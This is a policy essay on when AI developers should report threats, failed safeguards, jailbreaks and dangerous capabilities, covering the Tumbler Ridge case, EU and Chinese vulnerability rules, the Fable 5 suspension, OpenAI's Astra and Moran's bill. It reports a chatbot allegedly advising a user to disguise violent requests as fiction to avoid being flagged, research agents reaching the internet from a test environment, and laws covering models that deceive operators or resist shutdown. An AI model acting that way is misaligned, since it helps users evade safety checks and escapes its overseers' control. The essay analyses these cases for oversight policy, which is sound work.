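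BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that an automated review had flagged messages about gun violence, and that employees discussed calling the police but decided against it. OpenAI concluded that the messages didn't meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

The word "imminent" made a large difference, because the shooting came eight months after the ban and a person who is still planning an attack may pose no imminent risk. The banking standard doesn't require imminence. A comparable rule for AI would probably have required a report by the end of July 2025, because OpenAI must have suspected something to ban the account. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting, according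 to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that Van Rootselaar had later used a second account. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine said that ChatGPT had described the effect of a shotgun in a crowded classroom and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that she would "never get flagged again". OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment on the article. The office of Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI had reviewed past cases, strengthened how it assesses threats, and set up direct contact with the national police's cybercrime center.

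Ministers had threatened to legislate after the shooting, and the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10. The bill would not require companies to report users to the police. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) explains that companies would have to publish "the criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to notify the police, along with the number of notifications. A five-year review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

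British Columbia had asked for compulsory reports to police. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the federal minister responsible, Marc Miller, preferred guidelines on when platforms should report, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill would let a new regulator issue such guidance, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

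Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had argued for this kind of transparency in March. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he wrote that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders criticize a bad threshold before somebody died. But OpenAI says it applied the threshold it had in June 2025, so publication would have helped only if criticism had persuaded the company to change that threshold.

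Bill C-34 isn't law. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass* (2026), which covered a November 19 committee hearing, reported that the bill still needed approval from both houses of Parliament. The committee was still hearing witnesses in early December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

### Privacy, false suspicion and unmonitored models

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a bank. Geist told BetaKit that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees little difference with a chatbot. A company that faces penalties for missing a threat will scan more conversations and keep more data, and a user may mind a police officer reading a conversation far more than software scanning it. Developers can argue that they already scan conversations, as OpenAI did in this case, and that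 a reporting duty mainly changes where the results go, but these concerns make that argument only partly convincing.

Leaving out police reports doesn't remove this problem. An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, points out that a chatbot can't interrupt dangerous conversations unless the company monitors the harmless ones too. An AI law could copy the American rule on child abuse material and require companies to report only what they find. Companies would then have a reason not to look, which the "reason to suspect" standard discourages.

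There is some evidence that surveillance discourages people from looking up information they may legally read. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles had dropped sharply after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Surveillance might deter chatbot users less, because many already know that companies can read their conversations, or more, because they reveal more to a chatbot than they do by reading an encyclopedia.

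False suspicion is likely because real attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its software flags 90% of the planners and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else (these numbers are invented). It would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be planning an attack. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent people and none of the planners, nearly half of the remaining reports would concern planners. Human review therefore matters more than the software, but reviewers have to distinguish murderers from novelists by reading what they typed, and *Mother Jones*' account suggests that some murderers will pose as novelists.

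A mistake can harm the person reported. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. A secret report about a chatbot user would be harder to challenge, since the user might never learn of it. The law could at least require a person to review each report before a company sends it, and require the government to delete reports that lead to no further action.

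Some users will move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so that no company sees their requests. This objection is stronger for skilled hackers and state-backed groups, who have the equipment and the patience, than for people acting in anger or distress. If *Mother Jones* is right, Van Rootselaar returned to the same service after it had banned her. A reporting law would therefore probably catch careless attackers more often than careful ones.

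### Reports about people and reports about safeguards

Many of these objections apply to reports that identify a user. A developer can also report that its safeguards failed without naming anybody.

| | The safeguard worked | The safeguard failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The user seems to intend serious harm** | Report the person | Report both |
| **The user shows no sign of intending harm** | No report | Report the safeguard |

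The police may need to know about a man who asks a model to help him bomb a building he has named, but if the model refuses, the refusal shows no weakness in the model. If a researcher gets the same model to produce instructions for a nerve agent, the police have no reason to investigate the researcher, but other people could use the same method. Ortega's proposal fits the researcher's case well, because the model's answer would disprove a claim that it can't provide such help. The proposal would usually exclude the man's request, since a refusal supports the developer's claims.

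A report about a person helps the police stop that person. Whether a developer files one should depend on how strongly it suspects serious harm. The report should contain the user's identity and the relevant messages, and the developer should send it quickly and keep it secret. A report about a safeguard helps engineers prevent the next failure. Developers should file one whenever a safeguard fails, whatever the user intended, and send it to an agency with technical staff, which could warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

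Putting reports of suspected misuse on the same form as reports of near misses and hazards would make each less useful. The secrecy that protects a police investigation would stop the agency from warning other developers. Researchers who look for weaknesses would also have good reason to stop if finding one put their names in a police database.

The Canadian debate has mostly been about reporting the person. OpenAI's monitoring worked on Van Rootselaar's first account, and the dispute is over what the company should have done with what it found. If *Mother Jones* described the second account accurately, two safeguards failed, because the ban didn't keep her out and the chatbot helped her avoid detection. OpenAI could have reported both failures without giving the police anyone's conversations, though it would have had to find the second account first.

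## Model flaws: reporting on discovery or on exploitation

A law that requires developers to report weak safeguards must also specify whether the duty begins when someone finds a weakness or only when someone exploits it. In cybersecurity, the European Union requires manufacturers to report software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while China requires them to report flaws as soon as they learn of them.

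### Europe's exploitation trigger

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", from phone apps to baby monitors. Under Article 14, manufacturers must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. A flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it against a system without the owner's permission. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, a manufacturer that finds and patches a flaw before anyone exploits it doesn't have to report it.

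Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation.
2. It sends a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a fix or a way to reduce the danger.

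The reports go through a single website to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents too, including some that could have compromised a product's security but didn't.

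The deadlines depend on what the manufacturer knows. *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that companies don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but that a customer complaint or a news story can trigger the deadlines.

The duty took effect on September 11, 2026, and early accounts describe the reporting website more than the reports. At launch the site worked only in English, and companies had to type each report into a form because they couldn't submit reports automatically. ENISA has also postponed the voluntary channel for near misses and for flaws that nobody has exploited. Until it opens, European regulators can't learn whether companies would report these without being required to.

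### China's discovery trigger

China's rules on software vulnerabilities, which took effect in September 2021, require companies to report flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. According to Mok (2021), *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a company's duties begin when it discovers a flaw in its product or hears of one from someone else. The company then has two days to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

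The main argument for requiring reports on discovery is that they give early warning. Evidence of exploitation usually means that there is already a victim, and skilled attackers try not to leave evidence. A government that hears about a flaw within two days of its discovery may be able to protect hospitals and power stations before the first attack.

But the government isn't always the most useful recipient. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw, later named Log4Shell, in a free software component that a huge number of programs use. He told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the component and could write a patch. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

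The main argument against reporting on discovery is that it gives the government a store of unpatched flaws. According to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security, a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that China controls several hacker groups and could immediately use the reported flaws in attacks. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China's reporting rules had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing and didn't trace a particular attack to a particular report.

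A well-intentioned agency can also lose what it stores. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until thieves obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. They published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

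Europe's store of reported flaws is less dangerous because at least one attacker already knows about every exploited flaw in it. Many other attackers would still like to have the list, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls it "an extraordinary target". The Act therefore lets national teams delay passing on details in some cases.

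Reporting on discovery also produces many more reports. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 768 software flaws that were first publicly reported as exploited in 2024, and the main public catalog added about 40,000 flaws that year. On those figures, requiring reports on discovery would produce about 50 times as many as requiring them on exploitation.

### How flaws in AI models differ

The best-known kind of model flaw is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Others include deliberately corrupted training data. Model flaws differ from ordinary software flaws in three ways that affect the choice of trigger.

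Developers often can't fix a model's flaws completely. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually correct the faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model impervious to jailbreaks. Developers can train a model to refuse more requests, or add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, but both measures also block some harmless ones. A law that lets a developer keep a flaw private until it has a fix would need to define how complete the fix must be.

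Jailbreaks have no complete fix, so a stolen one might work for longer than a stolen software flaw, which makes a government store of them more dangerous. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a new safeguard for every user at once, whereas WannaCry spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed a patch. Developers of open-weight models can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

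Several models may also have the same flaw. This happens in software too, as with Log4Shell, but a software maker can usually check whether its product contains the faulty component. Two AI models can share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways, and the only way to find out may be to test the same jailbreak on both. A report to one developer therefore leaves the others exposed unless someone passes it on.

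The third difference is that a test can look just like an attack. A researcher and a criminal can type the same words and get the same answer, and the developer can't tell from its logs what either does next. The EU's definition would fit this badly because it requires a malicious actor to exploit a system without the owner's permission, and most people who jailbreak a chatbot do it through their own accounts. A developer could argue that nobody had "exploited" the flaw even after a criminal had used the answer, although its terms of use presumably don't permit jailbreaking.

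### How developers learn about flaws now

Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 to adapt this practice to AI. They want a standard form for reports, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a central body that passes each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbors for outside evaluators in their advice to Governor Newsom.

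Developers share information about model flaws mainly through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the flaws the agreement covers. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared collections of jailbreaks.

Sharing a flaw doesn't guarantee that everyone defends against it. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI security describes testing four leading models with combinations of publicly documented jailbreaks. It called a combination "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok's developer, xAI, isn't a member of the Forum, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are. Google therefore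 had access to both the public research and the Forum's exchange, but its model was still far weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A reporting law that only spread information about flaws might not have changed that.

In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organizations led by Nvidia proposed a confidential system for sharing information about AI security incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that existing disclosure systems work poorly for AI agents because there is often no patch for an agent's misbehavior.

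### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a discovered flaw without public evidence that an attacker had used it. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organizations working on cyber defense.

News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export license before any foreign person could use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

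Most of what the public knows about the flaw comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor. According to the company, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, had mentioned only that the model identified weaknesses.

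Anthropic says its tests showed that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could write the same code. It also said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison with other models, but the report isn't public.

Even less is public about the government's reasons. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details and officials described their evidence only verbally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, a phrase that doesn't identify the earlier risks. Anthropic says that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's July results are consistent with that, but they don't show how well the June version would have done,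 because Anthropic had since added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

The government did not necessarily overreact. Officials had to judge a three-day-old model that Anthropic itself calls better at hacking than any other, and they had no agreed scale for jailbreaks. But if a single discovered flaw can take a product off the market for almost three weeks, companies have a strong reason to oppose a duty to report flaws on discovery, and to look less hard for flaws if such a duty exists. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process. It has also promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, so someone again has to decide which jailbreaks are significant.

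### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. A reviewer can raise a rating if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

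The Frontier Model Forum has also released a draft framework of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Under either scale, a jailbreak's rating can change as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. It would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate 0 today, because every security scanner can detect that flaw. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is awkward in a law, because a developer would need to know what its competitors' models could currently do to know whether it had to report.

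Comparing each model with the others could also hide a danger they all share. If five models have the same weakness, each developer can argue that jailbreaking its model gives an attacker nothing new, because the other four can be jailbroken the same way. All five developers could then rate the jailbreak at 0 and report nothing. The law should therefore set its threshold by comparing a jailbroken model with tools that are available without a jailbreak.

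### Three triggers compared

An AI law could require a report when a flaw is discovered, when it is exploited, or only when a discovered flaw is above a severity threshold and the developer has no fix by a deadline. In the earlier example, stage (a) is a wrong network rule that has opened a test environment to the internet, but no agent has used the opening yet.

| Trigger | Stage (a) | The reported Fable 5 jailbreak |
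|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Report, even if an engineer fixes the rule at once | Report |
| Evidence of exploitation | No report until an agent uses the opening | No report, on the public evidence |
| Severe flaw with no fix by a deadline | Report only if the opening is serious enough and still there at the deadline | Probably no report, if Anthropic's account is right |

Requiring reports on discovery would give the regulator the most information about stage (a), but much of it would concern mistakes that engineers corrected within minutes. Requiring reports only on exploitation would avoid this, but the opening would go unreported until stage (b), when an agent tries to get out. A law that copied the EU's wording might not cover even that attempt, because an agent that nobody instructed to attack isn't clearly a "malicious actor". To cover it, an AI law would have to count a model's own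 use of a flaw as exploitation.

The third trigger gives the developer a reason to fix the rule quickly. With a seven-day deadline, a developer that closes the opening on the first day has nothing to report, which is reasonable if nobody used it. But the opening may have existed for months before anyone noticed, so the law should also make the developer check its logs for that whole period and report if it finds that an agent got out.

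OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. If the problem had met the severity threshold, a seven-day deadline would have required OpenAI to close that access or report it by early June. An exploitation trigger that counted the agents' own actions would have applied even sooner. Either rule would have depended on someone recognizing what the staff had seen.

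The deadline is less useful for jailbreaks, because a complete fix may never exist. A developer could block the exact wording in a report and claim to have fixed the flaw, even though slightly different wording still worked. The law could require someone else to test the fix, as government researchers did with Anthropic's new safeguards.

The third trigger seems best for flaws that nobody has exploited, alongside a separate duty to report exploitation immediately. It would keep the government's store of reported flaws small, but these would be serious flaws that developers couldn't fix, which attackers would most want to steal. Developers could reduce the risk from theft by reporting what a jailbreak makes possible and which safeguard it defeats, but not the input itself. The agency would then have to ask for the input, under tighter security, whenever it wanted to check the developer's rating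 or help other developers test their models.

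## Dangerous capabilities: notice to government before any event

A developer can discover a danger even when everything is working as it should. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into a well-protected computer system, and the model succeeds, though no agent has escaped and no safeguard has failed. The developer may be pleased, because a model with this skill can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. In the four-stage example, this discovery could come before stage (a), the wrong network rule.

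Investigators can study what went wrong in a near miss and which barrier held, but when a lab finds a new dangerous capability, they have only a test result and a guess about what someone might do with the model. Croxton and colleagues begin their proposal for a voluntary reporting hub by asking whether a lab that found such a capability would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or "quietly patch it up before release". Patching is hard because a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the skill usually remains in the weights, and someone could still use it by stealing them or jailbreaking the model.

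A developer can also show that a model has a dangerous capability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. A model that breaks in during a test clearly has the ability, but a failure may be due to poor tools, too little time or chance. By the rule of three, a model that fails 30 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 10%, and at that rate an attacker who ran it 50 times would almost certainly get in. Ruling out a success rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures.

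### Duties based on a model's size

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was an early attempt to get these test results to the government. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller specialized model could still be dangerous.

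Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to report the results of any tests "the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software attacks, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that hadn't tested for one of these had no results to report on it.

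Commerce sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned to start within six months. Commerce would then send questions, including some about red-team results, and companies would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

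That is a light burden, but a quarterly schedule is slow for urgent news. A company that discovered a dangerous capability just after answering one set of questions might not have to mention it for more than three months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. The revocation removed the instruction behind the proposed rule.

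The EU AI Act also relies on size. Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission when its model qualifies as a general-purpose model with systemic risk because of its "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. Since developers plan their computing well ahead, the notice can come before training ends.

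Article 52 therefore requires a company to notify the Commission that a powerful model is coming, but not that a test has revealed the model can, for example, help someone make a nerve agent. In the Act, "high-impact" means roughly as capable as the most advanced models, which isn't the same as dangerous. The company can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

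### Kolt and colleagues' proposal

The IAPS paper mentioned earlier for its safe harbors, by Noam Kolt and nine co-authors in April 2024, is an early proposal for reporting capabilities themselves. The legal duty predates the paper, which cites Biden's order, but the paper goes into more detail about who should receive which information. Developers would report evidence that a model could, for example, deceive people, find and exploit software flaws, or help develop weapons. The reports would go to the government, other participating developers and independent experts. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trained its model.

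Kolt and colleagues would let developers receive these reports only if they also contributed their own. For biology, the evidence they had in mind included how much a model improves on existing methods that don't use AI. That comparison matters because a model that repeats a textbook may add little danger. They left open whether the duty to report should depend on a fixed date, such as a number of days before release, or on a capability threshold, which they thought might be harder to define.

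### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Moran's bill uses capability as a trigger. He has called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) includes three kinds of capability:

- **Cyberattacks:** capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" attacks on important software or infrastructure.
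- **Weapons:** capabilities that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by helping people who couldn't otherwise make or use them.
- **AI research:** evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

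The cyber and weapons items apply only if the capability could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The AI research item has a gap because engineers normally test a model's research skills by giving it research to do. A developer could therefore argue that nearly every relevant result was prompted and not reportable.

The bill also covers theft of model weights and behavior such as attempts to deceive operators or resist shutdown. It exempts some behavior that a test was designed to bring out, but the exemption doesn't cover capabilities. This makes sense because a model that deceives people only because a test pushed it to may not do so elsewhere, but a model that can write a working cyberattack in a test can probably write one for a criminal.

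A separate item covers near misses only when something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. At stage (b), the developer's monitor stopped the agent, so this item wouldn't apply. The developer would probably still have to report the episode as an attempt to obtain unauthorized access.

None of this would apply until Commerce designated "covered models". The department would have 180 days to write rules that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks. If officials had to name each model, a developer could find a dangerous capability in a new model before Commerce knew the model existed. Officials could avoid this problem by covering every model above a certain size. If they used a capability threshold instead, a developer might have to test its model just to find out whether the law applied.

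The developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". This wording suits a theft better than a capability, which doesn't occur on any particular day. Commerce could require a faster report if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It could also fine a developer up to $2 million for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

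Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs about a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. One example of a 48-hour case in Moran's press release, published by Gladewater Mirror, is evidence that a model can improve itself. Under the bill's text, though, such evidence would qualify only if it also presented an imminent or ongoing risk, and a result from an isolated test may not. The bill also sets a 30-day deadline, but the cross-reference in that provision seems to cover only supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about a first report that isn't urgent.

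Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two California Democrats joined as cosponsors in August, but PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* listed no votes as of August 25. Delo's November article described a bill of this kind as stalled. The same committee also has the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents and submit to outside verification. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November.

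### OpenAI's two statements about Astra

OpenAI's announcements about its model GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to decide when the deadline should start. The company's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each requires. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit severe, previously unknown software flaws or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

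The company reached its conclusion in stages:

1. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before, after several days of test results and assessments by experts.
2. On August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the evidence as preliminary.
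3. On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, after more evidence and further tests.

OpenAI made its voluntary announcement a day after its first conclusion, sooner than any of the rules above would have required. But a law also has to work for a company that would prefer not to disclose anything. The table applies the rules to the same dates, assuming Astra was large enough for every rule to cover it.

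| Rule | What starts the deadline | Deadline for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill, if "cannot rule out" is enough | The conclusion of August 6 | August 13 |
| Moran's bill, if the developer must believe the level was reached | The conclusion announced on September 1 | September 8 at the latest |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | The quarterly notice due October 15, then questions | Mid-November or later, if OpenAI had answered the previous questions before August 6 |
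| Article 52 of the EU AI Act | Knowledge that the model meets or will meet the condition | Two weeks later, but with no duty to report the cyber finding |

The bill doesn't use OpenAI's levels, so the first two rows are approximations. A model could "materially enable or accelerate" serious cyberattacks without being able to carry them out alone. OpenAI might therefore have had a reportable belief on August 6, or earlier, when the first test results came in. Under SB 53, by contrast, a capability finding isn't a critical safety incident.

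The case for waiting until September is that the first conclusion might have been wrong. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) described the August announcement as a warning rather than a final verdict. If every preliminary result led to a report, officials would spend time on models that later turned out to be harmless.

The case for August is stronger, because OpenAI didn't wait to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as its framework required. Evidence that makes a company change its own work is strong enough to justify a confidential notice to the government. If later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI could have withdrawn the notice,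 as the operator of the Dresden nuclear plant did. Waiting would also have left officials uninformed for 26 days, during which someone could have stolen the weights or an agent could have escaped.

A law shouldn't simply copy OpenAI's words, though, because a developer also "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in a model that nobody has tested. The duty to notify would need to depend on either some positive evidence, such as a successful attack in a test, or a standard for how much testing is enough to rule the capability out.

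### Who should set the level

OpenAI both defined Critical and judged whether Astra met the definition. The company knows its model better than anyone else, and in this case it reached an inconvenient answer. But a law that relied on developers' own levels would have the same weakness as one based on developers' own safety cases, because companies with stricter policies would report more.

Moran's bill avoids this by putting its own wording in the statute and having Commerce issue guidelines. Words such as "materially" and "serious" still leave much to the developer's judgment. A government could be more exact by defining a test and a passing score, such as breaking into a certain share of prescribed systems without human help. Like the jailbreak scales, the test would need frequent updates as other tools improved.

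The United States has begun to build a similar system for cybersecurity. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, which the government would use to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. An earlier draft reportedly called for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

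Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to reach a particular score. But a developer that can't see the test can't easily tell whether its model would meet the threshold, so a secret test would be a poor trigger for a legal duty. Participation is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

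Tying notice to the release date also misses dangers inside the company. OpenAI planned to move Astra's development into isolated environments with restricted network access, a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible for that breach, so a rule requiring notice 30 days before release would not have covered it.

A July 2026 Senate bill would have a new board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology assess risks. The bill defines frontier models as those that perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk, including models that someone could modify to reach that level (U.S. Senate, 2026). Covering modifiable models is important because a developer may test a cautious version of a model while a thief or another company trains the caution away.

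### Whether the duty discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Biden's order had this weakness in its early phase because it required companies to report only results they already had. Moran's bill has it too, because a developer that never checks whether its model can help make a biological weapon will seldom "know" or "reasonably believe" that it can.

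It is uncertain how much this would matter. Developers have other reasons to test, including their own safety policies and wanting to know what they are selling. In Astra's case, the finding had already slowed OpenAI's development schedule and, according to Fortune, led to a limited release. Filling out a confidential form is a small burden by comparison. Developers may worry more about what officials do after receiving the form, especially since the suspension of Fable 5.

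Moran's bill is meant to reduce that worry by exempting reports from public disclosure, keeping them out of lawsuits against the developer, and barring governments from using them to regulate or penalize the developer. But officials may still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. That exception is necessary because a report would be useless if nobody could act on it, but a developer may reasonably fear that officials would use the report to press for a delay.

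Requiring tests is a more direct remedy, because a company then gains nothing by remaining ignorant. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires evaluations, including adversarial tests, of general-purpose models with systemic risk. But it is hard to ensure that the tests are good. A company that wanted a reassuring result could give the model weak tools or stop after 30 failed attempts. The rules would have to set a minimum level of effort or let outside testers repeat the work.

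Requiring notice unless the developer has ruled out a dangerous level would change the incentive more than compulsory testing alone. The following rule is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or proposal:

For example, a law could require a developer that trains a model above a set size to notify the government within seven days of finishing training, unless prescribed tests have ruled out every capability on a government list. If the developer learned of such a capability at any other time, it would also have to send a notice within seven days.

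Under this rule, a developer that skips the tests has to send a notice, while one that tests thoroughly may not. Article 52 similarly sets a presumption based on size that the company can try to rebut. The rule would produce some notices about harmless models, but if it covered only about 15 companies, as Commerce's proposal would have, an agency could probably read them all. The rule would work less well if the prescribed tests were easy, because companies could then rule out a real danger.

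### Leaks and governments that want the capability

A notice of a dangerous capability is itself sensitive. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept such information or its intended recipients could misuse it. The Congressional Research Service notes that model details and cyber threat data collected in federal systems under Trump's order could attract attackers.

The danger of giving notice depends on what the notice contains. Reading that Astra can find unknown software flaws doesn't give someone access to Astra, though a thief would learn which company's weights are worth stealing. A list of the flaws Astra found in tests would be far more dangerous, because an attacker could use it at once. As with jailbreaks, the notice should describe the danger without giving the means to cause harm. The developer should send details of the flaws to the companies that can fix them.

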